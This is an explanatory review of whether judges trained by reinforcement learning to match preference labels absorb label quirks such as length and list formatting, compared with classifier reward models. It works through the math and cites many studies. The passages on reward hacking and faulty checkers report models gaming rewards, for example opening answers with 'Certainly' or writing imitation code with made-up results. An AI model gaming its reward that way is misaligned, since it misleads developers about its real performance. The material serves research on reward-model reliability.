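# Do judges trained by reinforcement learning to match preference labels learn the labels' quirks?

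## Two ways to train a judge on preference labels

A language model can answer a request for advice or a short story in many acceptable ways, and no simple rule can pick out the best one. Developers therefore use judges, models that score or compare other models' answers. They use the verdicts to rank competing systems, to select among candidate answers and often as the reward when training another model. Many judges learn from preference labels, which record which of two answers a person or program preferred. The older kind of judge is a classifier that outputs only a number. A newer kind writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers train it by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and reward it for agreeing with the label. Labels have regularities that have little to do with quality, such as a tendency to favor long or list-formatted answers.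 The question is whether the RL-trained judge learns these more strongly than the classifier does.

### What a preference label records

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents a labeled example as a prompt x, two responses y_a and y_b, and a letter, a or b, for the preferred response. Some datasets add grades. For example, the labels used for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano model rate each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and the comparison from 1 to 6 (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). Neither format includes the annotator's reason, so the label is the same whether the annotator chose a response because it was correct or because it looked thorough.

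People supply many of the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open collection of human annotations, and NVIDIA has used it to train judges of both kinds. The choice of annotators already shapes such data. For the early InstructGPT models, OpenAI screened labelers by how well they agreed with its own researchers, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). Other human labels are by-products of other activity, such as voting online. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) starts from pairs of Reddit stories and treats the one with more votes as preferred.

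Labels can also come from a model, as in *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trains on 100,000 examples annotated by GPT-4. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no annotators and instead builds 22,000 pairs so that one answer is known to be worse. For 17,000 prompts from real chats, the worse answer is one that a model wrote to a distorted version of the prompt. For 5,000 mathematics problems, it is a solution that doesn't reach the known result. This removes human taste from the labels, though they could still contain a regularity if the worse answers differ from the better ones in some surface feature.

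One reason to train a judge on such data is that it costs less than human annotators and can rate millions of answers, more than any team could read. Comparisons suit this training because people often find them easier and more reliable to give than absolute scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

### The classifier reward model

A classifier reward model begins as an ordinary language model. Its last layer normally turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word. In the reward model that *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes, NVIDIA's engineers replaced that layer with a "head" that outputs numbers. With a single number r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, the usual training objective is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives it in its standard form.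 If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, then

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the average over all labeled pairs of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; if it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and does so more strongly when the model gave that label a lower probability. Only the difference matters, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. This is in effect logistic regression on score differences. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the score stands for whatever aspects of the answer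 the labeler was using on the sampled data. The formula has no separate term for quality.

### One update of an RL-trained judge

A generative judge keeps its last layer and gives its verdict as text. During training, the judge receives a prompt and two answers, with an instruction to reason first and then name the better answer. The training program samples several judgments of each pair (five in J1, eight in Nemotron 3 Nano). Because sampling is random, the judgments differ in their reasoning and sometimes in their verdict. A script extracts each verdict and compares it with the pair's preference label. The match reward is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement in J1, and 1 and −1 in RM-R1.

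The next step turns rewards into a direction for learning. All four of the best-known RL-trained judges use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each sample with the others in its group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states the rule for the "advantage" of sample i:

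A_i = ( R_i − mean of R ) / ( standard deviation of R ).

If six of eight judgments match the label, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each matching judgment then has an advantage of +0.58, and each of the other two has −1.73. The update makes the text of the six matching judgments more probable and the text of the other two less probable, with a limit on the size of each step. Rewards of 1 and −1 would produce the same advantages, because the normalization removes the offset and the scale. Raychev and colleagues encountered this in their own code. They had added a bonus for judgments that stayed correct when the two answers swapped places, but it doubled every correct reward in a group, so the normalization canceled it.

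When all or none of the judge's samples for a pair match the label, every advantage is zero, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes for GRPO in general. The judge therefore learns only from pairs on which its samples disagree.

Most recipes add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. RM-R1's objective is the expected match reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the judge's output probabilities have moved from those of the model before RL. Developers choose very different values of β. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose a larger coefficient for their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, "to ensure the format and avoid severe biases". For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues used 0.01 for the 8-billion-parameter version and zero for the 70-billion-parameter one, to encourage exploration.

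The reward depends only on the verdict. A judgment that reaches A by checking the facts gets the same credit for every word as one that reaches A because A is longer. The prompts for J1 and JudgeLRM instruct the judge to disregard length and order, but the match reward does not enforce this. Where the labels favor longer answers, judgments that do the same will get a higher reward on average than judgments that follow the instruction. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that rewarding only the outcome adds considerable noise to training, since a correct verdict does not guarantee a sound critique. It also argues that a judge that must analyze each pair explicitly should be harder to sway by global statistical biases than a model that only scores. Both claims are plausible, but they support different answers to whether the judge will learn the labels' quirks.

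The match reward moves a judge a long way towards its labels. Raychev and colleagues trained a judge with 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold judge, a larger model whose verdicts were treated as the truth. The trained judge's agreement with those labels rose from 60.0% to 83.2% under GRPO, but only to 64.7% when it was trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning. However, agreement measures how well the judge predicts the gold judge's verdicts, so learning the gold judge's habits would raise it just as well as learning to understand stories.

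### Pairwise and pointwise judges

A pairwise judge compares two answers and picks one, while a pointwise judge gives each answer its own score. The classifier learns from pairs but scores answers individually, and generative judges come in both forms. Whitehouse and colleagues train a pointwise J1 from ordinary pair labels. It scores the two answers in separate passes and earns the reward if the preferred one scores higher. A judge that evaluates one answer at a time cannot favor whichever comes first, a known weakness of pairwise judges, but it can produce ties. DeepSeek-GRM mixes the two forms by giving each answer a score from 1 to 10 even when it evaluates several together.

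The four judges that recur in the literature all date from 2025. They differ in what comes before RL and in what they are rewarded for.

| Judge | Labels used in RL | Training before RL | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 (8B, 70B) | 22,000 constructed pairs | none specific to judging | 1 for a match, else 0 |
| RM-R1 (7B to 32B) | public preference sets for chat, code and mathematics | imitation of stronger models' reasoning | 1 for a match, else −1 |
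| JudgeLRM (3B, 7B) | GPT-4's scores | none specific to judging | graded: order of the scores, closeness to GPT-4's scores, format |
| DeepSeek-GRM (27B) | 237,000 labeled samples | fine-tuning on sampled judgments that fit the label | 1 for a match, else −1 |

JudgeLRM's scheme ties the judge most closely to its labeler, GPT-4. The judge gets 2 points for putting the two responses in the right order and 1 more for reproducing GPT-4's two scores exactly.

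### Training the judge and training against it

Training pipelines often use reinforcement learning twice, once to train the judge and once to train the policy, the model that answers users. Accounts of "RL with a reward model" can blur the two uses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes both. NVIDIA first trained the judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, on mostly human labels. The judge wrote eight judgments for each pair of answers, and the further its scores were from the label's, the lower its reward. NVIDIA then trained the policy, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The judge compared each answer with the next, and the last with the first, showing each pair in both orders. The resulting scores became the policy's reward.

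The judge is first trained to match the preference labels. The policy is then trained on rewards from the judge, so the labels affect the policy only through the judge. If the judge learns the labels' quirks, it does so during its own training. The policy's behavior then shows the consequences, because the policy can earn reward from any surface feature that the judge favors.

Papers from 2026 differ on how common this arrangement is. *RRC* (2026), from August, lists generative reward models as one of two mainstream types, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), from October, still calls them an emerging paradigm. Developers' own reports suggest that the arrangement is in use, but unevenly. NVIDIA has kept using it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a generative judge, trained on human preference data, that supplies rewards throughout the main RL stage and in a separate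 final stage, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the Nano recipe. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a judge with GRPO and a binary match reward, then uses it to train a story-writing model.

Other cases fit these two methods less neatly. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) is a hybrid that reasons in text but is trained in its RL stage with a log-sigmoid loss, like a classifier's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists a generative reward model as the primary reward signal, and its developers subtracted a length penalty because that judge preferred longer responses. This is evidence that developers use generative judges with a length bias, but not that RL caused the bias. All these examples come from developers who publish their training methods, so they are a poor guide to practice at closed laboratories.

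*Nemotron 3 Nano* justifies its choice of a generative judge by saying that such judges generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task better. That advantage would shrink or disappear if RL-trained judges learned label quirks more strongly than Bradley-Terry models do.

### Quirks, biases and errors

A label quirk is a pattern in the labels that depends on something other than answer quality. For example, labels have a length quirk if the longer of two equally good answers wins more than half the time. Not every correlation with length is a quirk, since a longer answer may win because it covers more of the question. Random mistakes by annotators are not quirks either, because nothing in the answers predicts them.

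A bias is the corresponding property of a judge. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish bias from error. A judge is biased if its verdict shifts systematically with tone, length, formatting or the framing of the comparison while task-related quality stays fixed. It makes an error if it misjudges the quality itself because it lacks knowledge or reasoning, and their example is a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36. A judge has a length bias if it correctly prefers the answer 6 when both answers are short, but switches to 7 when a paragraph of padding is added to that answer. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that flip in this way.

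A bias in a trained judge can have more than one cause. Suppose that in a set of pairs where both answers are equally good, annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time.

- Inherited bias was there before training on the labels. If the base model already chose the longer answer 60% of the time and still does so afterwards, the labels need not have taught it anything.
- Absorbed bias comes from the labels. A base model at 50% that ends at 60% has moved to the level of its annotators.
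- Amplified bias goes beyond the labels. A base model at 50% that ends at 75% favors length more than the people it learned from.

Testing only the finished judge cannot distinguish these cases. If a judge is at 75% and its base model was at 85%, training on the labels reduced the bias, even though the 75% alone would suggest amplification. To show absorption, a study must measure the quirk before and after training, and preferably train a second judge on labels without the quirk, since RL may also change a judge in ways unrelated to these labels. To show amplification, the study must also measure the quirk in the labels.

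Comparing an RL-trained judge with a classifier also requires using the same base model and the same labels for both. Even then, the two differ in more than the training method, because only the judge writes out its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their experiments, which compare judges that reason and learn by GRPO with judges that output only a verdict and learn by supervised training. A difference between those two could come from the reasoning, the reward or both.

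## What the training objectives predict

Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, but one is a list and the other is in paragraphs. Labelers choose the list 65.5% of the time, a rate researchers have measured in real preference data. The judge can't tell from any one of these pairs whether the labeler chose the list, so it can learn at most how often lists win. A classifier and an RL-trained judge use that frequency differently.

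### Matching the labels or maximizing agreement

Let g be the classifier's score for the list minus its score for the paragraphs. Its average loss over these pairs is

loss(g) = −0.655 log σ(g) − 0.345 log σ(−g).

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − 0.655, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the labelers' rate, at g = ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. The loss there is 0.644, compared with 0.693 for equal scores and 1.084 for a gap of 3. A large gap does worse than no gap because about a third of the labels contradict it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes log-loss as the most familiar proper scoring rule, a measure on which a stated probability does best when it equals the true one.

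The match reward has no such stopping point. If the judge picks the list with probability p, its expected reward is

0.655p + 0.345(1 − p) = 0.345 + 0.31p,

a straight line that rises all the way to p = 1. A judge that always picks the list earns 0.655. One that picks it 65.5% of the time, as the labelers do, earns only 0.548, and a coin toss earns 0.5. Copying the labelers' rate is probability matching; always choosing the more frequent option is maximizing. In the words of *SanSi* (2026), a 0/1 reward "trains the answer, not the probability".

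The penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens this effect slightly. With a penalty coefficient β, the best policy adds 0.31/β to the judge's initial log-odds of picking the list. If the judge starts out even and β is 0.1, the log-odds rise from 0 to 3.1, and the judge picks the list about 96% of the time. At the same β, a judge that initially picked the list 30% of the time would end at about 90%. With the β of 0.01 that Whitehouse and colleagues used for the smaller J1, the judge picks the list practically always. To reproduce the labelers' 65.5% from an even start, β would have to be about 0.48. GRPO shifts the judge further toward the list than this calculation suggests, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as the judge's samples become more alike. With groups of eight and β at 0.1, the judge ends up picking the list more than 99% of the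 time.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, arrive at the same picture by following GRPO's updates through time. Their subject is a checker that sometimes accepts bad solutions and rejects good ones. They summarize its quality by J, the rate at which it accepts good solutions minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. For the list example, "good" simply means a verdict for the list. The labels accept that verdict 65.5% of the time and the opposite verdict 34.5% of the time, so J is 0.31. If x is the probability of a verdict for the paragraphs, η the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the reward, then

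dx/dt = −η (J/s) x²(1 − x)².

The right-hand side is negative whenever J is positive, so x shrinks towards zero even if the labelers' preference is slight. The size of J affects only how fast x shrinks. If the labels favored lists 51% of the time, x would approach the same endpoint about fifteen times more slowly. A real training run might stop long before then, and with only a few samples per pair, chance could easily outweigh such a weak signal.

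Experiments on mathematics and code broadly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Rewards that were correct only 60% of the time were thus enough for nearly full learning, and the arithmetic would be the same if the 60% reflected a preference for lists. The theory doesn't fit every model, though. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J would still be 0.4.

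Whether a generative judge matches or maximizes also depends on the training algorithm. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that methods using the same 0/1 reward increase different functions of t, the probability of a rewarded answer. Plain policy-gradient training increases t, and GRPO increases roughly arcsin(√t). In the list example, both are largest when the judge always picks the list. In rejection sampling, the developer draws judgments until one matches the label, then fine-tunes the model on it. This increases roughly log t, which, like the classifier's logarithmic objective, is largest when the judge picks the list 65.5% of the time. By this account, the fine-tuning that DeepSeek-GRM receives before RL should pull it towards matching, and the RL stage should pull it towards certainty.

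A developer can also change the reward. *SanSi* subtracts the model's stated probability from the 0/1 reward, so a confident mistake earns a lower reward than a hesitant one. On average, the updates then follow the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. Over three runs, RL with this reward reached accuracies of 71.6%, 71.7% and 71.7%, and supervised training reached 71.3%, 72.6% and 72.0%. The stated probabilities were slightly more reliable under RL in every run. This suggests that the 0/1 reward, rather than RL in general, pushes models to certainty.

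### The same winner under both objectives

The difference between 65.5% and near-certainty mostly disappears when the classifier has to pick a winner, so it is weaker evidence that RL exaggerates the quirk than it first appears. With a gap of 0.64, the list has the higher score in every such pair, so the classifier always picks it. Both objectives have the same best decision rule, which is to choose whichever answer the labels favor more often than not. Judged by their verdicts alone, both judges amplify the bias, because they choose the list more often than the labelers' 65.5%.

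The same holds when the answers differ in quality. Suppose labelers would choose the paragraphs 60% of the time if both answers had the same format, which is a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If the list format is worth 0.64 regardless of quality, it outweighs that lead. Labelers would then choose the list 56% of the time, and both ideal judges would pick it. If the paragraphs would instead win 70% of the time with equal formatting, their lead of 0.85 is greater than 0.64, and both ideal judges would pick the paragraphs. Adding list formatting would therefore flip the same verdicts for both judges, so their bias sensitivity rates would be equal.

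The two judges differ in how strongly they favor the list. In the 56% case, the classifier scores the two answers only 0.24 points apart. The RL-trained judge, starting with no preference between them and with β at 0.1, picks the list 76% of the time. This difference matters little for ranking two chatbots, but it may matter a good deal when the judge's output is used to reward another model.

These predictions assume unlimited labels, training that reaches the optimum and models flexible enough to represent the best rule. Any difference in verdicts must therefore come from the starting model, the optimization path or the limits of the data. With finite data, for example, a classifier can memorize individual pairs and keep widening their score gaps beyond 0.64.

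Real judges fall short of a common optimum. DeepSeek trained a classifier, DeepSeek-BTRM, that is the same size as its generative judge, DeepSeek-GRM, and, by Whitehouse and colleagues' count, was trained on the same number of preference pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists both judges' results on a benchmark of human votes, where the classifier agrees with 68.3% of the votes and the generative judge with 64.7%. This could mean that the classifier has learned more of human taste, including its quirks, but it also leads by 66.7% to 59.8% on questions with a known correct answer, so it may simply be the better judge.

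The optimization method can matter even when the labels stay the same. Whitehouse and colleagues compare J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same constructed pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of compared outputs. At 8 billion parameters, J1 agrees with 60.3% of the human votes and EvalPlanner with 55.5%. At 70 billion, the gap is smaller, with J1 at 66.3% and EvalPlanner at 65.6%. Training on these labels, which contained no human votes, left both large judges close to the untrained model's 65.9% agreement, but raised accuracy on questions with known answers from 65.7% to 72.9% for J1 and 70.2% for EvalPlanner.

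### What the judge must sample before it can learn

The best reason to expect an RL-trained judge to learn the labels' quirks less thoroughly than a classifier is that RL can reinforce only judgments the judge already produces. A classifier learns something from every label, but if an RL-trained judge agrees with a label 5% of the time, the chance that eight samples contain at least one match is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. In the other 66% of cases, all eight rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

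The objectives differ in how much one labeled pair changes the log-odds of agreeing with its label. The figures below come from each objective's formula, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Current probability of agreeing with the label | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with log-loss | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| RL with the plain 0/1 reward | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

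When agreement falls from 50% to 5%, the classifier's push nearly doubles, while GRPO's falls to a quarter of its size. GRPO's push disappears when agreement is zero, and Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of RL cannot create a way of reasoning that the starting model never uses. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds the same limit when the reward is the model's probability of giving the reference answer, which on average equals the 0/1 reward. Rewarding the logarithm of that probability avoids the limit because the logarithm changes steeply when the probability is near zero.

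If some labelers preferred a list full of errors to a correct paragraph, a competent judge would rarely sample a verdict for the list. GRPO would therefore learn slowly from that label, while a classifier would make its largest updates on it. In a training run of ordinary length, the RL-trained judge should learn less than the classifier from labels that flatly contradict its initial judgment.

The sampling limit protects the judge much less from mild quirks. In the original example, the judge starts out equally likely to give either verdict, so over 99% of groups of eight contain both. Nearly every pair therefore produces an update, and the updates favor the list. Formatting is also most likely to decide the verdict in close calls, which is where the sampling limit is weakest.

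### Staying close to the starting model

A judge can often predict the same labels in more than one way, such as by checking facts or by noticing which answer looks more organized. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL tends to find the solution closest to the starting model. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, both with supervised learning and with GRPO using a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities and had a smaller KL divergence from the original model.

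In a small experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Supervised training prescribed one arbitrary pattern among the many correct ones. RL allowed any of them, and the network stayed closer to its original behavior. When the researchers calculated the correct pattern closest to the original network and used it for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with RL. The advantage therefore came from the solution that training reached, and RL reached a nearby one because it learned from the model's own samples. In a further test, an RL variant that ignored wrong answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised training.

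*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters change less and forget less when trained with GRPO than with supervised variants. KL divergence is less closely linked to the loss of other abilities there, with a correlation of 0.52, and some models changed a lot but forgot little.

If RL keeps a judge close to its base model, it should limit the biases the judge picks up from the labels but preserve those it already had. When the base model mostly compares answers on accuracy, RL should build on that and be slower to add a new habit, such as counting bullet points. But if the base model already favors neat structure, RL is unlikely to remove that preference as long as the labels reward it.

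However, this evidence is a poor guide to how RL-trained judges compare with classifiers. The studies compare RL with supervised training on written outputs, whereas a classifier has no distribution over texts to stay close to. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that RL converges to the nearest policy among those that always earn the reward. But when labels disagree about pairs that look alike to the judge, no policy always earns the reward, so the theorem does not directly apply.

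A judge can also become heavily biased while its KL divergence from the starting model stays small. Going from an even choice to picking the list in 96% of cases adds only about 0.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and picking it every time adds 0.69. Those amounts are for an entire judgment, which can run to hundreds of words, so a judge could learn the list quirk almost completely while most of its text stayed the same.

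### Gains from random rewards

Some of the changes RL makes to a model do not come from the labels. The best-known case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark when researchers trained it with random rewards. Correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. The random rewards carried no information about the answers, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards.

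Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on step size, known as clipping, favors whatever the model already tends to do. Another is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each benchmark problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random or wrong rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes its own training data as free of such overlap and argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

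*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the starting model matters even when the training data and rewards are the same. The study compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when training on more selected data had begun. Both learned from the same stored responses and coin-toss rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. The runs varied widely, and one took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%. Because the problems were newly generated, memorized test questions cannot explain the whole effect.

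The prompt matters too. Mao and colleagues trained another checkpoint on meaningless random tokens in place of the questions. When an instruction to solve a math problem preceded the tokens, accuracy in some runs rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

None of these experiments trained a judge, but they show why comparing a judge before and after training requires a control. RL may strengthen a preference for lists that the judge already had, perhaps with help from a prompt that asks for a structured comparison. Training copies of the judge on random labels would test for this, but one such run would not be enough because the coin-toss runs varied so widely.

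### Full reward for a bad reason

The best reason to expect an RL-trained judge to learn more of the labels' quirks is that the match reward doesn't check its reasoning. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models how faulty reasoning can still reach the right option through a mixture of systematic preference and random guessing. Guesses succeed more often when there are fewer options, and a pairwise judge has only two, so a pure guess earns the reward half the time.

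A judge can raise that return by using a quirk in the labels. When two answers are equally good, a careful judge has to guess and earns 0.5 on average, while a judge that picks the list earns 0.655. Suppose that half of all pairs are like this, and that the other half have a clearly better answer, which the labels favor 90% of the time regardless of format.

- A judge that looks only at quality earns 0.70 on average.
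- A judge that always picks the list earns 0.58.
- A judge that looks at quality first and picks the list when in doubt earns 0.78.

The reward thus favors learning both to assess quality and to prefer lists. A benchmark of clear-cut pairs would show that the judge got better at assessing quality, but it would miss the preference for lists.

Training also does little to remove bad reasons that lead to the rewarded verdict on a pair. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows that, with a KL penalty and a 0/1 reward, the best policy multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by the same factor. If the base model reached its verdicts for the list by praising the format seven times out of ten and discussing the content the other three, the trained judge would keep that ratio. In Rad and colleagues' model of training without the penalty, the most common rewarded line of reasoning replaces the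 others, so the judge would end up giving only the praise for formatting. A better reason can become more common only by earning more reward on other pairs. How often trained judges reason this way is an empirical question.

Work on faulty checkers suggests which quirks a judge is likely to learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word, right or wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin their answers with it and mostly kept calculating correctly, but they stopped improving. When the word was "python", they learned to write imitation code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

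The outcome depended largely on how often the wrongly rewarded behavior appeared at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. Frequent behaviors led to a plateau if they accompanied correct answers and to collapse if they accompanied wrong ones. Rare behaviors that accompanied wrong answers died out. A preference for lists plausibly belongs in the plateau group, because a judge often picks lists from the beginning and a well-organized answer is often a good one. If so, the judge would improve for a while and then settle on a rule that mixes quality with format.

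The overall number of wrong labels may be a poor predictor of the result. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept numbers close to the right one, training stalled. When they halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or below the right number, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, yet the models ended up worse. The one-sided error seems to have pushed them steadily in one direction. A list quirk is one-sided in the same way. Still, a model that solves arithmetic problems can add a word to its own answer, while a judge can only give more weight to the formatting of the answers it reads.

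### Surface tokens and hidden representations

Separate theoretical work examines whether some kinds of judge depend more on surface wording than others. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a classifier reward model with an "implicit" one, the kind DPO trains. The implicit model has no scoring head. It bases an answer's score on how much more probable the answer has become under the trained language model than under a reference model. Both kinds can start from the same language model and use the same labels and Bradley-Terry loss.

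They nevertheless generalize differently. Let h stand for the hidden representation of a prompt and answer, the vector that the network computes before its last layer. If training adjusts only the scoring head, one labeled pair changes the classifier's score for a new answer by

Δr(new) = c · ⟨h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩,

where c is positive and the brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The words of the new answer matter only through its representation. An implicit model's update also depends on whether the same tokens recur, and it can lower the score of a paraphrase of the very answer that the labeler chose.

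In a controlled test, the researchers trained classifiers and implicit models on short statements of agreement and disagreement, then reworded the statements. The classifiers still ranked all of them correctly, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The gap was smaller on ordinary chat data, where the classifiers' accuracy after paraphrasing or translation was 66.5% and the implicit models' was 60.2%. The implicit models did better when the subject changed to mathematics or code, with 72.0% accuracy against the classifiers' 62.1%.

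This is not evidence that RL-trained judges rely more on surface tokens. Such a judge is not an implicit reward model, because it reads the answers as input and writes a verdict, although both keep the language model's usual output layer. Razin and colleagues also examined a simple generative judge, whose score is the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is good, and their main conclusions about classifiers held for it too. They did not examine judges that write out their reasoning or learn by RL, so the question remains open for those judges.

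A classifier that is robust to rewording can still learn to prefer lists. A reworded list is still a list, and the hidden representation probably records that. If chosen answers in the training data are lists more often than rejected ones, the formula raises the score of every new answer whose representation shares that feature. The mechanism that lets a classifier recognize a good answer in unfamiliar words would also make it prefer lists on topics that the labels never covered.

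## Quirks in preference labels and in the classifiers trained on them

A judge can learn a quirk from its labels only if the labels contain one. Researchers developed a simple test for such quirks on an older task, natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis certain (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The task should require reading both sentences.

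### Guessing the label from half the input

For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI's test examples correctly without the premises, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it reached about 53%, against a baseline of 35%.

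The workers' shortcuts left clues to the labels in the hypotheses. Workers often used "nobody" or "never" to contradict a premise. They replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", to write something that followed from the premise. Neutral hypotheses often added a purpose or a cause, which made them longer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. The instructions probably encouraged some of this, because their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were strong signs of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.

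Models that read both sentences seemed to use the same clues. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly and 72.7% on the others. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, so the artifacts may not explain the whole gap. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses this test. Its hypothesis-only model is most confident about contradictions and relies mainly on words such as "not" and "nobody".

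### Hiding the prompt

The corresponding test for preference data is to hide the prompt and predict the label from the two answers. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a close variant that keeps both answers but pairs them with a prompt from another example. Neither answer fits the new prompt, so a judge that still prefers one must be responding to something in the answers themselves, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase.

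Such mismatches are rare in ordinary training data, since both answers are nearly always on topic. Liu and colleagues prove that without them, one cannot always tell from the labels what the annotators were following. If longer answers were always better by exactly the same degree, a judge that rewarded length would fit the labels as well as one that rewarded quality. Real data are less extreme, but in the researchers' training set, which combined eight public sources into 700,000 pairs, the chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. A program that only counted tokens would therefore match the labels about that often, compared with 50% for guessing.

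The test is harder to interpret here than for language inference, where the label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. An answer can be bad whatever the prompt, for example if it breaks off halfway or makes no sense, so some success without the prompt is legitimate. The test also misses quirks that depend on the prompt, such as favoring answers that agree with the user, because a judge can't recognize agreement without knowing what the user thinks.

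Another difference is that SNLI's workers wrote the text that contained the clues, whereas annotators of preference data usually choose between answers that models have written. The pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues constructed for J1 are closer to SNLI, and a classifier trained on them without their prompts would show how much the construction reveals about which answer is labelled better.

### What human labels reward

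We can learn little about why longer answers win by counting how often they do. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separated length from other features in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants each held several conversations and rated every response from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation. The researchers compared responses to the same prompt, controlling for model, display position and the other text features they measured.

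Length had the strongest association with the ratings. Responses one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points. The corresponding figures were 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by 2.14 points. These figures do not prove that people like length for its own sake, since the median response had only 57 words and a longer one often had room to say more. When participants later compared two responses from the same model, the association with length fell to 1.84 points.

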